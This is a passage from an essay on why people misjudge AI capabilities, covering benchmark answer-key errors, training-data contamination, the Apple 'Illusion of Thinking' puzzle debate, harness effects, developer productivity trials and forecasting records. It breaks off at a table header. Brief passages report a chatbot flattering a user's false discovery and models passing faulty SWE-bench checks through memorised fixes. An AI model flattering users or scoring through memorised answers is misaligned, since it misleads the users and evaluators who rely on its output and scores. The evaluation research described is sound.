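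ChatGPT's answers were long, fluent and confident, and they agreed with him. Asking again added very little, just as a second judge who copies the first adds nothing. If a chatbot praises 95% of real discoveries and 90% of false ones, and one claimed discovery in 10,000 is real, then still only about one in 9,500 of the discoveries it praises is real. The user would learn more from a chatbot that had not taken part in the conversation, and even more from a test that the idea could fail.

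Both episodes gave mathematicians good reason to be wary of the next announcement, but neither showed what AI systems would be unable to do. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. Understanding AI describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. The announcement came seven months after the mistaken claim about GPT-5 and four months before that autumn's proofs began to appear.

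## How tests and answer keys misstate ability

An automatic test avoids some of the biases of human readers, because a program that compares an answer with a stored one gives no credit for confident writing. But people write the stored answers and decide what the program should accept, and the test repeats any mistakes they make every time someone uses it.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on 10 of them.

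| System | Answers that are right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gets everything right | 100 | 90 |
| Repeats all 10 of the key's errors and makes 5 of its own | 85 | 95 |
| Makes 10 errors, all on questions where the key is right | 90 | 80 |

The system that gets 15 questions wrong outscores the one that gets everything right because the answer key contains errors. No system can score above 90 on this test without repeating some of them. A system might repeat them because it has seen the key, or because it learned from people who make the same mistakes.

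A faulty key does less harm when the systems differ a lot in ability. With 10 wrong answers in the key, a score can be at most 10 points too high or too low. The test will always rank a system that is right on 70 questions above one that is right on 30, but it can't reliably rank systems that are right on 85 and 100. The same key may therefore work well for years and then mislead people once the systems get good.

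### Estimating accuracy without a correct key

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) describes a way to show that a model is more accurate than people even when nobody has a fully correct key. It works for tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The method finds a ceiling for the accuracy of the human labellers and a floor for the accuracy of the model. If the model's floor is higher than the labellers' ceiling, the model is more accurate than the average labeller.

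The ceiling comes from how often the people agree with each other. Suppose two people are each right on a share *a* of the items. If one person's success tells us nothing about the other's, both are right on *a*² of the items, and they agree whenever both are right. They may also agree on some wrong answers, so they agree on at least *a*² of the items. Two people who agree on 81% of items can therefore be right on at most 90%. For a larger group, the ceiling is approximately

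average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between pairs)

This assumes that one person being right doesn't make the others less likely to be right. That is usually plausible, because some items are easy for everyone. It could fail for a group with two kinds of specialist, each good at the items the other finds hard.

The lower bound on the model's true accuracy is its score against the group's pooled answers, such as the majority vote. This score can be wrong only on items where the pooled answer is wrong, because there the model gets credit for making the same mistake and none for answering correctly. Xu and colleagues assume that on those items the model gives the right answer at least as often as any particular wrong one. If so, the score misses at least as many right answers as it counts wrong ones, and the model's true accuracy is at least as high as its score.

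On a test of positive and negative reviews, the ceiling for the average person was 93.9%, and a model called StructBERT scored 97.1%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the ceiling was 87.9% and a model called SemBERT scored 91.9%. Allowing for luck in the choice of items, Xu and colleagues were 62% confident that StructBERT beat the average person and 99.99% confident that SemBERT did. (The first test had 1,821 items and the second had 10,000.)

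The assumption behind the floor is the weak point. The system in the table that scores 95 gives the key's wrong answer on all 10 faulty questions, so the method would put its accuracy at 95% or more when it is really 85%. The assumption held when Xu and colleagues checked it on a task of finding the most common colour or shape in pictures. But the models in that check had learned from computer-generated pictures, which presumably gave them little chance to pick up human mistakes, whereas StructBERT and SemBERT had learned from labels written by people much like those who made the key. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of answers that are certainly correct, which seems essential for models trained on human labels.

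### Audits of real answer keys

Some errors in answer keys are easy to spot. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a reading test. Test-takers read that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, then answer whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The key lists "yes" as the correct answer.

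Programming tests use automatic checks instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model reads a description of each problem and writes a fix, which must pass checks it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

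The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems it covered (59.4%), or 16.4% of the full 500. Since o3 usually passed the other 362 problems, they probably include fewer checks that reject good work.

The announcement's summary puts all 82 down to checks that reject working solutions, but the details are more varied:

- In 49 problems, the checks insisted on one particular way of writing the fix. One set of checks looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned, so a fix that used any other name failed at once.
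- In 26 problems, the checks covered features that the description left out. In one case the original programmers had repaired three faults together. The description covered only one of them, and the checks covered all three.
- The other 7 problems had various other faults.

If all 82 problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. Progress may have slowed simply because models were running out of problems that were possible to pass, but an observer might have concluded that AI was reaching its limits.

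OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a programmer who separately audited the whole set reports that between 15% and 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that programmers wrote the checks to confirm one specific change, so the checks tend to be too strict for judging other solutions.

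Some of the "broken" tasks must still be possible to pass, though. According to The Decoder, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of them were impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. Models might pass broken tasks by guessing what the checks require or by remembering it from training.

Mathematics tests contain errors too. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. The percentages from these audits are easy to confuse because they refer to different sets of problems.

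| Test | Auditor | Share with faults | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 59.4% | 138 problems that o3 often failed, out of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | About 30% | The test's tasks, as an estimate |
| SWE-bench Pro | *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | 15% to 24%, counting only unsolvable cases | The whole set |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | 42% | All the problems |

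OpenAI sells AI models, so it has an interest in blaming the test when they fail. But it published examples of faulty problems that anyone can check, and in the same announcement it gave evidence that its own model's scores were partly inflated.

### What a failed test leaves open

Even with a perfect key, a test only measures what a system did on one occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish this performance from competence. They cite Firestone (2020) for the usual definitions, in which competence is the knowledge behind an ability and performance is observable behaviour. They prefer to define competence as the capacity to do a task under ideal conditions, which avoids the question of whether a machine knows anything.

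A student's test performance can overstate their competence if they cheat, or understate it if they are nervous. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are quick to look for the first kind of mismatch in language models but rarely look for the second. They describe two biases that result.

The first mistake is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of ability, when something incidental may have caused it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can tell that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. She could ask the model which sentence is better, or check which sentence it assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the second test. Asking the model also requires it to answer a question about grammar, which many fluent speakers find difficult too.

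Unequal test conditions can have a similar effect. In one experiment, people did better than models on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

A test can also miss an ability by stopping the model's computation too early. One experimental model was given a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars. The person had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big, and the model had to fill the gap. After a few steps of internal processing it ranked "jars" higher, but after more steps it ranked "glow sticks" higher, which is correct.

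The second bias is to dismiss an ability because the system doesn't do the task the way people do. A model can add if it has a general method that works on new numbers, not just memorised sums, even if no person would use that method. Millière and Rathkopf argue that what matters is how widely the method works.

Critics can reasonably worry that this approach excuses every failure, because someone who believes in a model's ability can always think of another obstacle. Researchers can settle this by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again, without doing the task for the model. People may still disagree about which obstacles are incidental to the ability being tested. In one dispute, models did worse on letter puzzles when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Defenders blamed the counting that the new version required, which models of the time did badly. But a critic could reply that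 the test was meant to measure how well models cope with an unfamiliar alphabet.

People can also set the wrong standard for machines. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. For example, a researcher might demand a nearly perfect score from a model but dismiss people's mistakes as slips.

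Human scores can also be too low, which makes models look better than they are. Declerck and colleagues looked at how researchers had measured human performance on popular language tests. For one test, the researchers measured people on only 100 questions, 3% of those the models had to answer. For another, they paid people $3.60 an hour, which is unlikely to have encouraged much effort. A claim that a model is "superhuman" may rest on a comparison like this.

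Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, recommends reporting how difficult a task a system can handle instead of the percentage it gets right. A score of 80% on a set of mazes is hard to interpret without knowing how big the mazes are. "It reliably solves mazes up to 20 squares wide" would remain true if someone added easier mazes to the set. Reporting difficulty takes more work because the tester has to understand what makes a task difficult, which people can easily get wrong, as the next example shows.

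### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people took as proof that AI models can't reason. The researchers tested models that write out long working before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four kinds of puzzle and made each puzzle steadily bigger.

The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

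Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed almost completely on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write less working, though they had plenty of room left. Giving the models a correct method didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

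Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were at fault. (By Lawsen's account, Claude Opus did most of the writing, and a later version corrects errors in the first.) One objection was that the longer solutions exceeded the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models work with. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so a solution for 12 disks needs about 41,000, but one for 13 needs about 82,000.

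This is correct for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those with more than 12 disks. But it doesn't explain the failures on smaller ones. The models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, where a full solution needs fewer than 3,000 tokens. With 8 disks, they typically made their first mistake after about 40 of the 255 moves. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, and quotes one output: "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That would explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

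*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanation by asking another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still ran into trouble at about 8 disks, so the length of the answer can't have been the whole problem.

Lawsen's second objection was much stronger. In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With 6 or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. Shojaee and colleagues had included these unsolvable versions and counted every one as a failure by the model. They later removed them, and pointed out that the models they tested had already failed with 3 pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

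That defence holds for the models they tested, but not for reasoning models in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with 3 pairs. It also reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, though it did badly with 4 or 5 pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings but is easy, because two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is across. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

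Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right. This shows that a model can produce a correct method and still fail to write out the moves. The result is weaker evidence of reasoning, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and their training data probably included many such programs. There were also few trials.

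Another possibility is that the models understood the puzzle but made occasional slips. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete 31 moves without a mistake 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time and 1,023 moves almost never. Its accuracy appears to collapse even though it is equally good at every move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports a repeat of the experiment with the disks relabelled at random, so that models couldn't rely on a memorised solution. Accuracy fell as it would if small errors were accumulating.

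Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out one kind of chance error. They set DeepSeek-R1 to always choose its most probable next word, and it still failed at 8 disks. But this setting would not remove any small errors the model made in working out which word was most probable. Still, a fixed rate of slips doesn't explain why Claude got more than 100 moves into the puzzle with 10 disks but made a mistake before move 50 with 12. More disks may have been harder for it to track.

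The Apple experiments show that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures without help, even when they had the instructions. That matters to anyone who wants to leave a model alone with a long task. The experiments don't show that the models were unable to reason, since most people would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 handwritten moves. They are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

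### The software around the model

Shojaee and colleagues didn't let the models write and run programs, which would have made the Tower of Hanoi trivial. They compare this to a mathematics exam where students can't use software because the teacher wants to see whether they understand the method. This is a reasonable way to study what a model can do alone, but most people care more about what it can do with its usual tools.

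The software that connects a model to those tools is called its harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as code that writes the model's instructions, processes its answers, runs tools for it and tracks progress through a task. A benchmark score for such a system therefore measures the model and the harness together.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve, show how much the harness can affect a score. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

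ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, because the standard harness is the same whichever company made the model. If one company's model runs with custom software and another's doesn't, nobody can tell whether the difference in their scores comes from the models or the software.

The higher score is still informative because no harness can solve the puzzles by itself, so Astra must have been able to solve nearly all of them under favourable conditions. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, the lower score understated its competence. The 99.9% is the more useful figure for judging what the system could do when a company sets it up well, especially if the concern is that it might do something dangerous.

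Identical conditions aren't always fair either. Burden points out that a dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, partly because it can't read. A standard harness could disadvantage some models in a less obvious way. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize did, lets readers see how much the results depend on the setup.

### Scores that are too high

A model can also score well because its training data included the questions. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public software projects, and AI companies train models on public software. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to find out what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini reproduced both when given only a problem's identification number.

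Having seen the answers helped models pass the faulty checks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The check for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't clearly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a setting with that name. A model that wrote an equally good fix without this memory would have failed. Checks that are too strict therefore reward models for having seen the answers, which is worse than lowering every score by the same amount.

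These examples show that models remembered some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. Comparing results on an old test and a new one of similar difficulty can give an estimate. Shojaee and colleagues did this with a mathematics competition for American school students. People scored higher on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the 2025 questions were easier, but the models scored lower. The models may have seen the 2024 questions in training, though the 2025 questions could also have been harder for models but not for people.

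A model may also pass a test with unusable work. METR has found that code that passes automatic checks is often not good enough for the people who run a project to add to their software. The checks show whether the program gives the right results in certain cases, but they rarely measure whether other programmers can read the code and change it later, and a project needs that too.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was poorly suited to finding checks that accept bad code, because it examined only problems that o3 often failed. Someone has to read the solutions that passed to find such checks.

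Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel and make a test look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model attempts 100 programming tasks and passes the checks on 70. The project's programmers would accept only 40 of those 70 solutions, plus 10 that failed the checks. The model therefore produced 50 usable solutions. Its score is only 20 points too high, even though the checks were wrong on 40 tasks.

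## How people estimate what machines can do, and how often they were wrong

Most people judge an AI system by asking it a few questions and guessing from the answers what else it can do, without ever looking at a benchmark score. This works well with people. Someone who watches a colleague solve a calculus problem can assume that the colleague can also add, because hardly anyone learns calculus without learning addition first. The same assumption can be wrong about a machine, which may have learned to solve calculus problems without learning to add.

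### Generalising from one answer

For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) ran an online survey in which each participant read a question and estimated the chance that an AI model would get it right. Participants then saw a model's answer to a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects such as law, literature and arithmetic.

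For most pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change what people expected of the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those in the survey. BERT's predictions for random pairs suggest that people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For example, people learn little about whether a model can do advanced chemistry from its right answer to an easy question about colours, but a wrong answer may make them doubt that it can.

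Using one answer to predict how someone will do on other questions is sensible with a student, but it can fail badly with a model. Meta's Llama-2 70B worked out a quantity in economics correctly, then got a basic sum wrong. It kept track of which footballer was playing in which position, then failed on an almost identical question. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

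A stronger model can be less useful to its users than a weaker one. Suppose model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, a combination nobody would expect in a person. A user has 100 questions of each kind and tries both models before deciding which questions to give them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What the user concludes | It can only do arithmetic | It can do all of this mathematics |
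| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |

Model B can answer everything that model A can and gives twice as many right answers, but a third of its answers are wrong. The two models are equally useful if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and model A is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

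Vafa and colleagues then estimated how eight real models would do. Let *b* be a person's estimate of the chance that the model will be right, and let *y* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for each question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. A person who uses the model gains 1 with chance *b* and loses α with chance 1 − *b*, so it is worth using only if *b* is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1 that threshold is 50%, and with α = 99 it is 99%. The researchers scaled the average score to lie between 0 and 1.

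GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, so the result means that people would trust GPT-4 slightly too often. But the gap is small (the best model at 99% scored 0.392), and each score comes from only 500 pairs of questions, with BERT standing in for people. The example of models A and B shows that the problem can occur, but these figures are weaker evidence that GPT-4 had it.

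Each participant saw only one answer before revising an estimate, but regular users see many and may learn a model's weak points. Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating the survey as people get more experience with AI.

### Abilities in an unfamiliar pattern

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. They call an intelligence "familiar" if its strengths and weaknesses are like ours. A "strange" intelligence may far exceed people at some tasks and make mistakes at others that almost no person would make, sometimes within the same subject.

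They argue against ranking all minds on a single scale of intelligence. Such a ranking needs a weight for each kind of task, and they see no way to choose the weights that isn't arbitrary. Suppose a system scores 95 for mathematics and 40 for planning, while a person scores 50 and 80. If the two count equally, the system leads by 67.5 to 65. If planning counts for 60%, the person leads by 68 to 62.

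Image-recognition programs are a good example of strange intelligence. A change to a picture that is too small for people to notice can make a program name the wrong object. Critics have taken this as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack intelligence. They also cite 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, in which the programs responded consistently to features of the pictures that people can't see.

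They conclude that one bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high score on one test, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that it has broad ability. This seems right, but the paper doesn't measure how strange AI systems are in practice, or whether their results on different tasks usually rise and fall together. If they do, a judge can still learn a lot from a few results. Whether they do also affects what to expect after the Riemann proof because, as Understanding AI suggests, models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

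People also judge systems by slogans about how they work. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) discusses several that mislead in opposite directions. "Just autocomplete" is partly accurate, because models learn at first by predicting the next piece of text, but people can infer little from it about what a finished product with tools can do. People who describe models as emerging minds make the opposite mistake by treating skill at a task as evidence of beliefs or desires. Lin recommends asking which specific tasks a system can do reliably, which is a better question but takes far more work to answer.

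Asking an AI system what it can do doesn't help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve.

In another experiment, the models could accept or decline paid tasks, gaining $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them. After seeing their earlier failures, all the models still estimated their average chance of success at above 50%. Some, including several Claude Sonnet models, learned to decline more tasks and earned more as a result.

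### Developers who felt faster

People can misjudge AI even when they use it for their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR in the first half of 2025. In it, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They first estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

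| Estimate | Minutes with AI, for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers recorded the time for each task themselves, so their own records contradicted their overall impression. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been very small, but even 2% is far from the 20% saving they thought they had made.

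These developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Some found that the work took less effort with AI, and they may have mistaken that for speed. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code but more time instructing it, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

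Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two were that the developers already knew the projects very well, and that the projects were large and complex, averaging over a million lines of code. A programmer starting a small new project might have seen a speedup instead.

METR (2025) was concerned that people would read the trial as evidence that AI tools are not useful in general. It had recently found that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. A reader who dismissed the tools because of this trial would generalise too far from one result, as people in Vafa and colleagues' survey did from one answer.

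METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the results. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

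The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, so it saves 26% overall. If the developer leaves those two out of an experiment, it will measure a time saving of only 10%.

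METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. METR thinks the developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a separate analysis of the data, gives an estimate of 20% using values deliberately chosen to favour AI.

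Surveys avoid this problem but bring back the one that the first trial exposed. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey in which people estimated how much AI multiplied the value of their work. They put it at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR has doubts about the size of these figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, and an early look at people's public work suggests that the highest estimates are too high. (The value of someone's work is not the same as their speed, so an increase in early 2025 would not contradict the slowdown.)

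### Forecasts that expected too much

Many of the most famous failed predictions about AI came from the field's own leaders. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they could not.

In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. No such machine existed by 1978. Minsky disputed the quotation, so it is better evidence of what Life's readers were told about AI than of what he believed.

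In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. Hinton's advice didn't follow from his forecast, because a program could beat radiologists at reading scans without replacing them. They also discuss cases with other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

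### Forecasts that expected too little

The usual example of underestimating machines is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In 1965 he wrote dismissively about how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program called Mac Hack. But Dreyfus maintained that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting what later ones could do. If so, his statement quickly went out of date, but it was not a failed forecast.

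More recent underestimates are clearer because the questions were precise. In 2021, forecasters predicted how well AI would do by mid-2022 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The best model scored far higher than they forecast.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups thought an AI was unlikely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores.

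Many people also expected the Clay Institute's Millennium problems to last longer. Understanding AI reports forecasts by superforecasters and by Terence Tao. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus are also relevant: Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* and one set by the user isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

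| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | January 2025 | 58% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved before 2028 |
| Metaculus users | November 2025 | 38% chance that AI would solve the next one |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year |
| Tao | 2026 | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050 |
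| Forecasters cited by Yudkowsky | November 2026 | The Riemann Hypothesis would fall in 2035 |

The proof came about 24 years before Tao's date. But Tao was speculating, and he may have thought much earlier dates were possible too. If 2035 was the forecasters' median, they gave a 50% chance that a proof would come sooner. And not everyone was surprised, since the Metaculus users of January 2025 thought a solution before 2028 was more likely than not.

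The superforecasters' 10% also depends on what "solved" means. The answer is yes if a correct proof only has to exist, but no for 2026 if the Clay Institute has to have accepted it, because the institute waits two years before doing so.

### When a solved task stops counting

Some people never have to admit that they underestimated a machine, because once it succeeds they decide the task didn't need intelligence. This habit is called the AI effect. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reputedly joked, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people considered mastery of chess a high point of human intellect until computers achieved it.

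The best defence of dropping a test once a machine passes it is that people sometimes discover the test was poor. Chess looked like a good test because people who play it well tend to be good at other things that need careful thought. Deep Blue then beat the world champion without being able to do anything else. It was reasonable to conclude that skill at chess is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person.

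Suppose someone believes that a machine with broad intelligence would have a 90% chance of beating the chess champion, and a machine without it only a 5% chance. A win then multiplies the odds of broad intelligence by 18. If they later learn that a narrow chess program also has a 90% chance, a win is not evidence for or against broad intelligence.

People can say this after any success, but it is more convincing if they can explain how a narrow system managed the task, or if they had the same doubts about the test beforehand. Enthusiasts should meet the same standard when they decide, after a model fails, that the task was never important.

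Yudkowsky argues that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was the mathematical result that people had most clearly named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Anyone who agreed in 2020 that it would be a warning, and now says that the proof shows only a talent for mathematics, should explain what changed their mind. This doesn't apply to people who always considered mathematics a special case.

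Mathematics can reasonably be treated as special because a model working in Lean can find out at once whether a proof is correct and try again if it isn't, which is impossible with most practical plans. Yudkowsky limits his own claim in a similar way, expecting the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". He worries because he thinks this includes building better AI.

### Is there an overall direction?

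The answer seems to differ between benchmark scores, practical use and dates for general AI.

Recent forecasts of how machines would do on precise tests of ability have mostly been too low. But the examples above all come from mathematics, so they are not independent. If the same improvements in mathematical reasoning led to the results on MATH, the Olympiad and the Riemann Hypothesis, those results are closer to one surprise than to three. They are also weaker evidence of how accurate forecasts have been in law or medicine.

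According to Globes, Martin Bridson of the Clay Institute now expects that scientific breakthroughs researchers thought were decades away may come much sooner. He may be right, but many sciences depend on experiments that take months or years, however clever the researcher is.

In practical use, people have more often expected too much, as the developers did in METR's first trial. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They found that the tools made programmers more productive at coding, but that these gains only partly carried over into finished software. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* gives the main figures:

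| Measure | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 30% more |
| Proposed code changes | 23% more |
| Time to review and accept a change | 49% longer, up from 7.03 to 10.48 days |
| Reviewers' comments on each change | 35% more |
| Completed software | No statistically significant increase |

Chen and Stratton attribute the AI agents' limited effect to code review, in which other programmers check a change before the project uses it. Suppose a change used to take 5 days to write and 7 to review. If AI cuts the writing to 2.5 days, but reviewers can't keep up with the extra code and the review grows to 10.5 days, the change takes 13 days instead of 12.

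MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes similar research, in which developers wrote much more code with AI but their releases of new software did not increase as much. This is good evidence that practical benefits have lagged behind the growth in code. It doesn't show that AI models have stopped improving or that the benefits will stay small, since firms may change how they review code. The comparison between firms also assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed similarly.

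Forecasts of general AI are the hardest to assess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say there may be no definite date to predict, because whether a system counts as generally intelligent depends on which tasks and environments people choose. Even if people agreed on a definition, the forecasts that have failed so far would give a distorted picture of how accurate such forecasts are.

Suppose that in 1965, 100 researchers each predicted the year general AI would arrive, and that it will arrive in 2045. Fifty predicted years before 2026, and the other fifty predicted years after 2045. In 2026, only the first fifty forecasts can be known to be wrong, and all of them were too early. The researchers therefore look too optimistic, even though half of their forecasts were too late. For the same reason, the failures of Simon's forecast and the one attributed to Minsky are weak evidence that people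 who name a date today are also too optimistic.

### Scoring forecasts fairly

To find out whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate what machines can do, someone would have to collect forecasts that each give a probability for a precise outcome, and score all of them. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

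| Stated chance | Number of forecasts | Milestones expected | Milestones reached |
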